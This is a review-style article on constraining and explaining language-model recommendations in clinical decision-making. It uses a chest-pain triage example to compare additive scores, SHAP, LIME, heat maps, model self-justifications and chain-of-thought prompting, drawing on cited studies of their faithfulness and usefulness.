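# Constraining and Explaining Language-Model Decisions in Clinical Practice

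## What a clinician needs from an explanation

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers have adapted LLMs to answer clinical questions. Given a description of a patient, a model can propose a diagnosis, test or treatment and give reasons in fluent prose. Two lines of research try to make this advice safe to act on. One tries to constrain what the model can conclude or do, and the other tries to show clinicians why it reached a particular conclusion. Both depend on what people mean by an explanation, a term with several meanings in medicine.

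### A chest-pain case

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical urgent-care clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The clinic starts with an additive score. An abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) adds 1 point, a raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause for the pain subtracts 1. A patient who scores 2 or more sees a cardiologist that day. A patient over 65 arrives with an abnormal ECG while the troponin test is still pending, so the nurse enters zero for troponin and gets 1.5, which is not enough. When the result comes back raised, she changes that one field and the total becomes 2.5.

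Every part of this rule is visible. Its four yes-or-no fields allow sixteen combinations, and only two of them reach 2 points. Both have an abnormal ECG, a raised troponin and no other cause for the pain, and they differ only in the patient's age, so age never changes the decision. A sceptical physician could work this out by hand in five minutes and ask for a better rule.

Later the clinic adds a chat assistant built on a language model. Staff paste in the same information and the assistant also recommends the fast track, citing the patient's age and ECG and treating the troponin as uncertain. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, from raised to normal. The assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture, but it would still lean towards the fast track. When the nurse updates the troponin result, both the recommendation and the reasons change, but staff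 can't check how those changes relate to the new result. Age is among the reasons here too, and nobody in the clinic can tell whether it made any difference.

Pafla and colleagues invented their clinic and made its assistant behave as badly as their argument required, but measurements on real models mostly point the same way. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave GPT-4 (the September 2023 version) 10,000 simulated patients with the seven items of the TIMI score, an established risk score in which every item counts one point. They repeated this in five separate sessions and examined the weight the model had assigned to each item. A positive cardiac marker such as troponin had a weight of 0.70 in three sessions, 1.05 in one and 1.40 in another. Recent aspirin use raised the model's risk score in four sessions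 and lowered it in one. The model's scores also differed from TIMI in 45% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the changing weights, because any formula with unequal weights will disagree with TIMI on many patients even if it never changes.

Answers are more consistent with newer models and narrower questions. A 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, describes an experiment with another chest-pain tool, the HEART score, in which GPT-4 put patients in the correct risk group in every run. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on repeated respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

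The physician asked which change would alter the advice, which is not quite the same as asking for consistency. Models are poor at identifying that change for their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, then name the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. With so few features, the researchers could run all 1,936 possible patients through each model and find the true answer. No model named it in more than 19% of cases. Without the instruction to keep the change small, OpenAI's o3 always named a change that worked, but in 34% of cases it did so by using the highest or lowest values in the dataset, which is little help to a physician who wants to know the point at which the advice would change.

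*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) set a related task using 150 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Six models had to make a small, realistic change to each case so that a specified different option became correct, and 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. One successful change raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct heparin dose. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel from male to female, and its answer stayed the same. MedGemma 27B, the best of the six, succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, while it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The test is somewhat harsh because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small change may make that option correct. Language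 models also judged the attempts, and no clinician checked their judgments.

### How a language model produces an answer and its reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The central operation in this computation is attention, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes as a weighted sum. For each token, the model calculates how much every other token matters to it and combines their numerical representations in those proportions. The software then picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Because of this randomness, the same input can produce a different output on a second run, as *Explainability in the age of large language models for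 healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) points out.

No step in this procedure corresponds to "add 1 for troponin". Any effect the troponin result has comes through the billions of computations the model performs for every word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies in those computations as inscrutable to the model's developers.

When the physician types "why?", the model predicts more tokens from the patient's details, the recommendation and the question. It has no separate component that reads back the computation behind the recommendation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calls the resulting explanation "a domain-level story, not a mechanism-level trace". For example, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5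 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found features that work like a lookup table (something near 36 plus something near 60) running alongside features for ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a valid method but leaves out the lookup it used.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* does not count this as a failing. It argues that people have no access to the workings of their own brains either, and that a justification that fits the facts of the domain is a correct explanation in the ordinary sense. The argument has some merit, since nobody expects a cardiologist to report what her neurons did. But colleagues can ask her what she would do if the troponin were normal and hold her to the answer, which they could not do with the clinic's assistant.

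Reasons that a model generates in this way can still carry information about its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked other models to predict how 18 LLMs would answer for slightly altered cases, including heart-disease patients. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the LLM's own explanation. That explanation also helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that the LLM has some access to its own workings. Among the recent commercial models they checked, roughly 6% to 9% of explanations misled every predictor. These were yes-or-no predictions from neat tables of features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, and found that the explanations of two ordinary Qwen models did not help. A free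 conversation about a patient is probably closer to the open-ended setting.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

When the physician asks "why?", they could be asking for any of four things and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Meaning | In the chest-pain case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the output | What actually moved the model to "fast track": the troponin, the age, or perhaps a turn of phrase in the nurse's note | Experiments on the model |
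| Medical justification | An abnormal ECG with a raised troponin suggests damage to the heart, which needs prompt review | Medical knowledge |
| Provenance | The troponin value came from this morning's laboratory report, the threshold from a named guideline | Looking up the record |
| Prediction of change | With a normal troponin the advice would be different | Changing the field and running the case again |

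A clinician can know what caused a result without having a justification for relying on it, or the reverse. The HEART score is a real counterpart of the clinic's rule. It gives 0 to 2 points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, and a total of 3 or less means low risk. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, its designers wanted something that doctors could remember and add up without a calculator, and they used no formal statistical derivation. Doctors could therefore see the cause of any HEART result from the start, but the best justification for relying on it came later, from patient follow-up. Among 2,388 patients at ten Dutch hospitals, 1.7% of those in the low-risk group had a major cardiac event within six weeks. With a language model, there is often a textbook justification for the answer, but its cause is unknown.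 *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs, finds that the great majority of work measures whether the model's conclusion is right and disregards how the model reached it.

Different people need different items from this table. The treating clinician has one patient and little time. In an emergency department, results arrive one after another, so the most useful items are prediction of change (which pending result would change the plan) and provenance (whether the model worked from the right values). A justification also helps, and it is the item a clinician is best able to judge. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025) found that clinicians preferred outputs they could interpret in context over full transparency about the algorithm. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for the evidence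 behind the output, its uncertainty, its relevant limitations and its bearing on the immediate decision.

Patients mostly need the justification, in plain language, and are rarely concerned with how the software weighs its inputs. According to the gastroenterology review, they should hear what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and they should be able to tell the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's recommendation.

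A hospital safety officer investigating a missed heart attack, by contrast, needs to know whether the error will happen again. That requires its cause and its provenance, meaning a log of what the model received, which version was running and what it produced. The model's justification is nearly useless here, because a model can produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives a similar reason for wanting explanations, which is to check that a system relies on the relevant factors. In a 2026 Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it. Verifying could mean checking whether the recommendation is medically sound or checking how the model produced it, but a clinician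 at the bedside can do only the first.

Regulators oversee a system across thousands of patients, so they need provenance that auditors can follow and test results that show how the output responds when findings change. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring transparency that lets people oversee the system, which is different from technical documentation of its computations. The exact legal duties depend on the jurisdiction and the use. Mesinovic and colleagues would set stricter requirements for riskier uses. Discharge summaries would need basic traceability, decision support would need stepwise reasons checked against guidelines, and autonomous triage would need "full transparency". Current language models cannot meet the requirement for triage if full transparency includes the cause of each output.

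### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations, plausibility and faithfulness, which correspond roughly to what clinicians prefer and what a safety officer needs. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the person relying on it believes it shows the model's reasoning. Their example is a judge who is given a prediction of reoffending, but the same concern applies to a physician who is given a triage recommendation.

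An explanation's usefulness and its faithfulness to the model need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will make better decisions with the highlights, because the nonsensical ones make them suspicious of the output, even though the highlights misdescribe the model every time.

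In *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that emergency physicians rated the interpretability of their chest-pain model at 4.5 out of 5. This high rating suggests that the model's explanations are plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. Wang and colleagues also warn that the model's reasons may be persuasive even when they rest on incomplete information. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Of the 35 medical papers in the sample, 14 relied on that text to interpret the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that commercial demand for user-friendly products also rewards explanations that sound right.

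The two broad routes to a faithful explanation are post-hoc explanation and systems that are interpretable by construction. A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, from a method or text that did not make it. Examples are the assistant's reply to "why?" and feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the output. In a system that is interpretable by construction, like the additive score, the explanation is the decision procedure itself. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. For example, researchers once read attention weights as a built-in explanation of what a model had relied on, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

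They also think that, because every explanation simplifies, we should ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input rather than expect perfect faithfulness. A clinic could accept explanations that fail on rare skin diseases if it had good evidence that, for chest pain, they reflect how the model used the ECG and troponin results.

### Control

Control means restricting the inputs a system may use, the steps it may take, the conclusions it may reach or the actions it may carry out. It is separate from explanation, and a hospital can have either without the other.

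Wang and colleagues kept fairly tight control over their model, TriageMaster-70B. They designed it for the first minutes after a patient arrives, so they gave it only the patient's account, medical history and vital signs, and withheld ECG and laboratory results. It may answer only whether or not the patient has a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related emergency). A clinician can therefore be confident that the hospital's troponin result did not influence the answer. In 512 patients at Chinese hospitals, the model caught 96.7% of the true cases and correctly cleared 92.3% of the rest. These restrictions and results do not explain why the model flagged a particular patient. The model does write out its reasoning, but the restrictions do not depend on anyone reading it.

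By contrast, the chat assistant in the imaginary clinic gives a medical justification whenever staff ask for one, but nothing prevents it from giving weight to an irrelevant remark in the notes or recommending that a patient with a raised troponin go home. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not prevent such errors. It would help the safety officer afterwards, but a physician would still have to catch the error before the patient left.

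## Explanations computed after the decision

A hospital that cannot see inside a risk model can still run it on altered versions of a patient's data and record how the estimate changes. SHAP and LIME both work this way. According to the 2025 review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, the three most common explanation tools in medical AI are these two and Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps over images. All three produce feature attributions. A newer option is to ask a language model to explain its own answer, or another model's, in words.

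### Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. Here the players are the patient's findings and the payoff is the model's estimate. In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of a heart attack at 0.10 when it has neither the troponin nor the ECG, 0.50 with a raised troponin alone, 0.30 with an abnormal ECG alone, and 0.90 with both. Together the findings add 0.80. The amount each adds depends on which the model gets first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

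| Order | Troponin adds | ECG adds |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| ECG first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

For any number of findings n, the share of finding i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the full set of findings, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it has only the findings in S. The term in square brackets is the change in the estimate when i is added to S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. With two findings, this fraction is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

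The shares always add up to the total change, here 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, so they are easy to misread as predictions of how much the estimate would fall without each finding. The troponin's share is 0.50, but removing it would lower the estimate by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30. The two differ because the findings together raise the estimated risk by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that extra amount equally between them. The estimate of 0.30 applies only when the troponin is missing. A normal result is evidence against a heart attack, so to see its effect a physician has to enter the normal value and run the model again.

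Many models can't accept a blank finding, so the software fills it in with values from other patients. This can produce combinations of findings that no real patient would have. With 20 findings, there are over a million groups of findings to evaluate, so programs often approximate the sum.

An explanation computed after the decision describes the model rather than the disease. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Age, low oxygen, blood urea nitrogen, lactate and breathing rate ranked highest, which any intensivist would find sensible. But lactate was missing for 81.5% of the patients in the test data, so some of its apparent importance may reflect whether a doctor was worried enough to order the test.

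### LIME, attention weights and heat maps

LIME describes a model's behaviour only for cases similar to one patient's. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), the program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, show the output for a 36-year-old with a glucose of 187 and a body mass index of 36.4, whom a model had classified as diabetic. LIME gave the high glucose a coefficient of 0.319, the body mass index 0.114 and the age 0.067.

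LIME makes its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same patient can produce different coefficients. A simple linear formula also cannot represent a finding that matters more in combination with another, as the troponin did above.

Reading a language model's attention weights takes less work than the methods above, because the model computes them anyway, but they don't show what affected the answer. They record only how the model mixed its tokens at one point in the computation. The model repeats this mixing over many layers, with several sets of weights in each, and after the first few layers the representation at the word "troponin" also carries information from the words around it. A large weight on "troponin" may therefore pass on information from other words, and later layers may not use that information.

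Heat maps colour the parts of an image or an ECG that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, for example, calculates how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's internal features and projects the result onto the image. A radiologist can see from the map where the network responded but not what it detected there. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), physicians studied maps from a model that infers a patient's sex from an ECG and could not name any meaningful waveform that the model consistently reacted to. The test was hard because doctors can't tell sex from an ECG themselves.

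Slight noise or movement of an ECG lead can drastically shift the area a heat map colours while the prediction stays the same, according to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team tested heat maps on chest X-rays, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that they are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which post-hoc methods gave reassuring explanations for untrained models.

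### Long clinical notes

LIME estimates which words influenced a classifier's prediction by deleting words at random, and a discharge summary can contain thousands of them. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to summaries from kidney-stone patients in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, using a classifier that predicted whether a stay would be longer than the median. In 20 summaries, removing the one or two words that LIME ranked highest usually cut the classifier's confidence sharply. Removing words ranked below third or fourth made little difference, so a clinician who reads a list of ten is mostly interpreting noise.

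Many of the highlighted items were numbers, underscores and words such as "and", "Your" and "no". In a clinical note, "no" can reverse a finding, although Miok and colleagues count it as uninformative. LIME obscures this by scoring "no" separately from whatever it negates. It also scores each word separately in phrases such as "chronic kidney disease".

Miok and colleagues also wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and a raised troponin, and used LIME to make 500 copies with words missing. One copy no longer mentioned the troponin or the breathlessness and was barely grammatical, yet the classifier gave it a 0.778 probability of a long stay. In all, 86 copies scored above 0.75. LIME fits its formula to outputs like these, so the coefficients partly describe how the model handles text that no clinician would write. Miok and colleagues do not give the score for the intact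 note, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) tries to fix this by having a language model write fluent variants in place of broken ones, but its tests covered only 150 short texts. The earlier *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025) extracted medical terms from each note and let LIME delete only those. In 20 cases, deleting the top-ranked terms lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting ordinary LIME's top words did (confidence averaged 0.668 over the deletions, against 0.742). But when LIME tests only medical terms, it cannot reveal whether the classifier relies on a formatting quirk or a hospital's standard phrases, which a safety officer would want to know.

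These classifiers output a single probability, which is the kind of number attribution methods need to divide among the inputs. When a chat assistant writes a page of advice, there is no obvious single number for the whole page. Researchers can attribute the probability of one word, such as "yes", but that leaves the rest of the page unexplained. This is one reason people ask the assistant itself to explain its advice.

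### Asking a model to justify its answer

To justify an answer, a model runs again and predicts more text, as the clinic's assistant did. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. SHAP and LIME have faults, but they do derive their numbers from the model's behaviour. To show the danger of exoplanations, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real and were told that they were.

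Sarkar goes further and considers it theoretically impossible for these explanations to reflect the computation. That seems too strong, because the second run uses the same network on the same patient and may well share tendencies with the first. This would fit Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations helped predictors slightly more than explanations from other models. The difference appeared in every model family, including the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to copy from. But explanations from other models still removed 28% to 33% of the predictors' errors, compared with 30% to 36% for a model's own, so most of the benefit came from information that any competent model could have supplied.

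The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes predictions. In breast cancer cases, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the altered case differed in whether the patient had received radiotherapy. The degree of malignancy affected the models' answers most, but changing it did not make their explanations more misleading.

Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their figures combine the two. Hong and Roth (2026) tested them separately in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using general-knowledge questions and older models such as GPT-4. Justifications written after the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy in predicting follow-up answers by 31.5 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 30.2. For a stronger judge, the gains were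 15.6 and 14.9 points. None of the questions was medical, but the results do not suggest that a justification is less informative merely because it follows the answer.

According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), asking a model for its reasons together with its answer can change how accurately it answers, so the clinician may get an explanation of a decision the model would not otherwise have made.

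Training may make a model's explanations more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used feature attribution to find the word that mattered most to a model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks, and there were signs of improvement on tasks not used in training. A model trained this way will presumably also learn the attribution method's mistakes.

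### Language models that narrate another model's decision

Tables of SHAP values are hard to read, so several groups now use a language model to turn them into prose. In *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system that does this, the narratives scored 0.79 for sense-making, compared with 0.27 for SHAP alone. The features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94% of the total SHAP weight.

Language models can still make mistakes when they turn a SHAP table into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked narratives against their SHAP tables on five datasets. Mistral Large stated at least 90% of the patients' or students' values correctly, but on one dataset it got the direction of a feature's effect right only 81% of the time and its rank only 72%. When all the leading features favoured a student's passing, it and a smaller Mistral model sometimes presented them as risks. In a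 chest-pain clinic, the same mistake would present a normal ECG as a warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mostly handled such cases correctly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that can catch these errors by extracting every value, direction and rank from the prose and comparing them with the table. A narrative that passes this check matches the table, but it is only as faithful to the model being explained as the SHAP values are.

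In other systems the narrator never sees the attributions. Zhu and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, an intensive-care patient's data and another model's predicted risk, and asked it to explain the risk. They compared its reasons in 14 cases with the three features that SHAP ranked highest. Half the explanations shared no feature with that list, although 93% pointed in the right direction. When they split the task into four steps, including one for consulting guidelines, the explanations cited clinical criteria far more often and their plausibility score rose slightly (from 0.67 to 0.70), but average overlap with the SHAP features fell from 0.17 to 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fourteen cases and one small model are limited evidence, but there is no reason to expect a narrator to guess correctly what drove a model it has never examined.

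TT-XAI has the same gap because its language model received the discharge note and the extracted medical terms, but not the classifier's attributions. Three specialists scored ten pairs of explanations for clarity and clinical usefulness. The average score rose from 2.58 to 3.15 out of 5 when the prompt included the terms, though one specialist slightly preferred the explanations written without them. These scores don't show why the classifier predicted a long stay.

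Mannocci and colleagues built a more elaborate system. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicts diabetes, LIME explains the prediction, and a language model called Mixtral draws on a medical reference library. Mixtral can put LIME's output into plain language. It can also make its own prediction from the patient's data and explain it. The system displays this second explanation only if the two predictions agree, which they did for 82% of the test patients.

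Agreement between the forest and Mixtral is a weak safeguard. The forest was right for 75% of patients and Mixtral for 71%. Given their 82% agreement, both were wrong for about 18% of patients, so more than a fifth of the displayed explanations supported a wrong prediction. For the patient with a glucose of 187, the prediction was right and the explanation matched LIME in treating glucose as important, but the reasoning was still unsound. The dataset records glucose two hours into a tolerance test, when the threshold for diabetes is 200 mg/dL. Mixtral applied the lower thresholds for fasting patients and treated this one value as enough for a diagnosis.

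### The case against relying on post-hoc explanations

Two articles in 2021 warned against using post-hoc explanations at the bedside. One of them, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), accepts that such methods can help people study a model across many patients but rejects them for decisions about a single patient. According to the summary of this objection in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on intuition instead. An attribution also gives no reason to believe that the output is true.

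In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues object more broadly to post-hoc methods, which fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first. They argue that the second model can't match the first perfectly, or there would be no difference between them, and that the reasons it gives may have no causal connection with the prediction. A clinician who reads those reasons gains "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the system works. They also object that a tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels, can produce a very different explanation, and that an approximate explanation may mislead investigators after an error.

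If regulators approve only models that a simple formula can approximate well, they may exclude the most accurate models for images or genetic data.

Their alternative depends on the task. For detecting abnormal heart rhythms, they would accept an opaque model that had been shown to work in clinical trials, as doctors accept drugs whose trials they have never read. For deciding which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they want an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because people are entitled to know the rule in advance. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which is what the physician in the chest-pain clinic wanted.

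Grote considers interpretability by design the most promising answer to opacity in medicine generally. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a version for text called rationale extraction, in which one component selects passages from a note and another makes the prediction from those passages. A clinician then knows which passages the second component received, but not why the first selected them or how the second used them.

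### The replies

Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. Clinicians can interpret glucose and body mass index, unlike a single pixel, so they can judge whether it makes sense for these features to drive a prediction. This helps them spot absurd reasons, such as a normal laboratory result that the model counts as a warning sign. It helps less when the stated reason is sensible but did not drive the prediction. The argument is also weaker for long notes, where the features are fragments such as "no".

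Cinà, Röber and colleagues also argue that a hospital can demand both explanations and trials, and that explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. In 2022 they wrote that developers discard the vast majority of models at that stage thanks to explainability techniques. In the published version, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), they say only that this may happen. They also call explainable AI "a useful tool", where they had earlier called it "our main tool against loss of control".

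Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argue that they can still be useful. An approximation can give clinicians functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output will change when the input does. It can also make clinicians more accurate. In one experiment they cite, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's output came with a heat map. And it can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside information about how developers built the system and how often it is right. They argue that explanations help under some conditions, and acknowledge other experiments in which explanations increased automation bias or made people's decisions worse.

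They also ask why critics hold software to a higher standard than doctors, whose explanations are often biased and rarely describe how they reached a judgement. One of their footnotes suggests an answer. A manager says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, but he really fears for his position. His justification is good, but nobody can act on it, because finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, a clinician cannot act on a model's explanation that cites the troponin result if the model would have given the same advice without that result.

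### Applying the debate to written justifications

Both 2021 articles predate ChatGPT and address attributions and heat maps. The charge of false understanding applies more strongly to a language model's justification of its own answer. Babic and colleagues worry that users will build a misleading story from attributions, but a language model writes the story for them. It also provides no measure of how well its justification fits its outputs, whereas the fit of LIME's formula to a model's outputs can be measured.

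Language-model justifications can be unstable, as Shapley and LIME explanations can, but the remedies differ. Exact Shapley values are the same every time if the model and the comparison patients stay fixed, and LIME becomes more stable with more samples. Removing the randomness from a language model makes it repeat one justification word for word, but doesn't make that justification more accurate.

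Ghassemi and colleagues criticize explanations of decisions about individual patients but see some use for explanations aggregated over many. Analysts can average SHAP values over thousands of patients and discover that a model relies heavily on age, but thousands of written justifications are much harder to combine, so they lose some of that use. The worry that requiring explanations would exclude accurate models doesn't apply here, because any language model can produce a justification on request. For the same reason, a regulator who required one would learn almost nothing about the system.

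Of the defenders' claims, functional understanding is the easiest to test. Researchers can ask people to predict the output for an altered case with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this test on written explanations, as did Hong and Roth, and both groups found real but incomplete gains. Testing team accuracy requires experiments in which clinicians work with explanations that are sometimes attached to wrong advice. Cinà and colleagues claim that explanations weed out bad models early and that clinicians who read them notice failures. Developers and hospitals could test these claims by counting how often each happens.

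Whether an explanation justifies acting on a recommendation depends partly on professional standards, including how much evidence a doctor needs and whether software should meet a higher standard than a colleague. But an explanation is evidence for a recommendation only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong, and researchers can measure whether it does.

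## Reasoning written before the answer

A model can also write its reasons before its recommendation. This chain of thought then becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer, unlike a justification written afterward.

### How written steps can change an answer

For a patient case x, the probability that a model writes a particular text y is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

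Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is everything the model has written before it, and T is the length of the text. Suppose the chest-pain assistant first writes that the troponin is raised and that nothing else explains the pain. Those words are then in y_{<t} when the model writes "fast track", so they can raise or lower the probability of that phrase, which they couldn't do if the model wrote "fast track" first. Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation, because the network does a fixed amount of work for each token and can use the text to store intermediate results.

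Writing out the reasoning before the answer can substantially improve accuracy. In *ControlMed*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model that can answer with or without a chain of thought. On MedQA, it scored 78.0% with the chain and 64.5% without. On PubMedQA, where each question comes with a relevant research passage, the chain added only one percentage point.

Written steps can also lead a model away from the right answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' exam questions, surgeons had followed 14 patients with thigh-bone fractures and called their work a cohort study, and the model had to choose why a journal editor considered it a case series. With a medium-length chain of reasoning, the model noted that there was no comparison group and correctly chose "lack of risk calculation". With no limit on length, it made the same observation, but then returned to the small number of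 patients and chose that instead.

Early users had to ask for a chain of thought in the prompt, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 write one by default, as *Medical reasoning in LLMs* explains. Narang, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a study in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview outperformed physicians on several common clinical reasoning tasks. Such results do not show that a model's chain of thought is faithful to how it reached its answer.

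### Prompts that impose a clinical order

Doctors learn to work through a case in a set order: findings, differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain them), evidence for and against each, and a conclusion. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts that ask for this kind of reasoning improve a model's diagnoses. They took 518 diagnostic questions from MedQA and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the disease themselves. Each prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples. In the differential-diagnosis version, the first example listed six possible causes of breathlessness after hip surgery, noted that tiny skin haemorrhages favoured a fat embolism, and gave that as the diagnosis.

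| What the prompt asked for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step deduction, with no particular method | 46% | 76% |
| A differential diagnosis, then the answer | 38% | 78% |
| Associations between findings and diseases | 48% | 77% |
| The physiology behind the findings | 40% | 78% |
| A probability updated with each finding | 42% | 72% |

Writing steps helped GPT-3.5 considerably, since it scored only 31% when it answered directly. Making it follow a doctor's method did not help, and its accuracy fell significantly with the differential-diagnosis and physiology prompts. No clinical method made a significant difference to GPT-4. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 34% with a differential diagnosis and 38% with ordinary steps, which was also not a significant difference. The probability prompt's examples may have hurt its results. One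 gives a final probability of 55% for a heart attack but then concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow a heart attack.

Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons GPT-4 did not benefit. It may reason too differently from doctors for their methods to help, or it may already have been doing as well as the vignettes allowed. It may also have been explaining its diagnosis post hoc, in whatever format the prompt requested. If so, the written reasoning contributed no more to the diagnosis than it would have if written afterwards.

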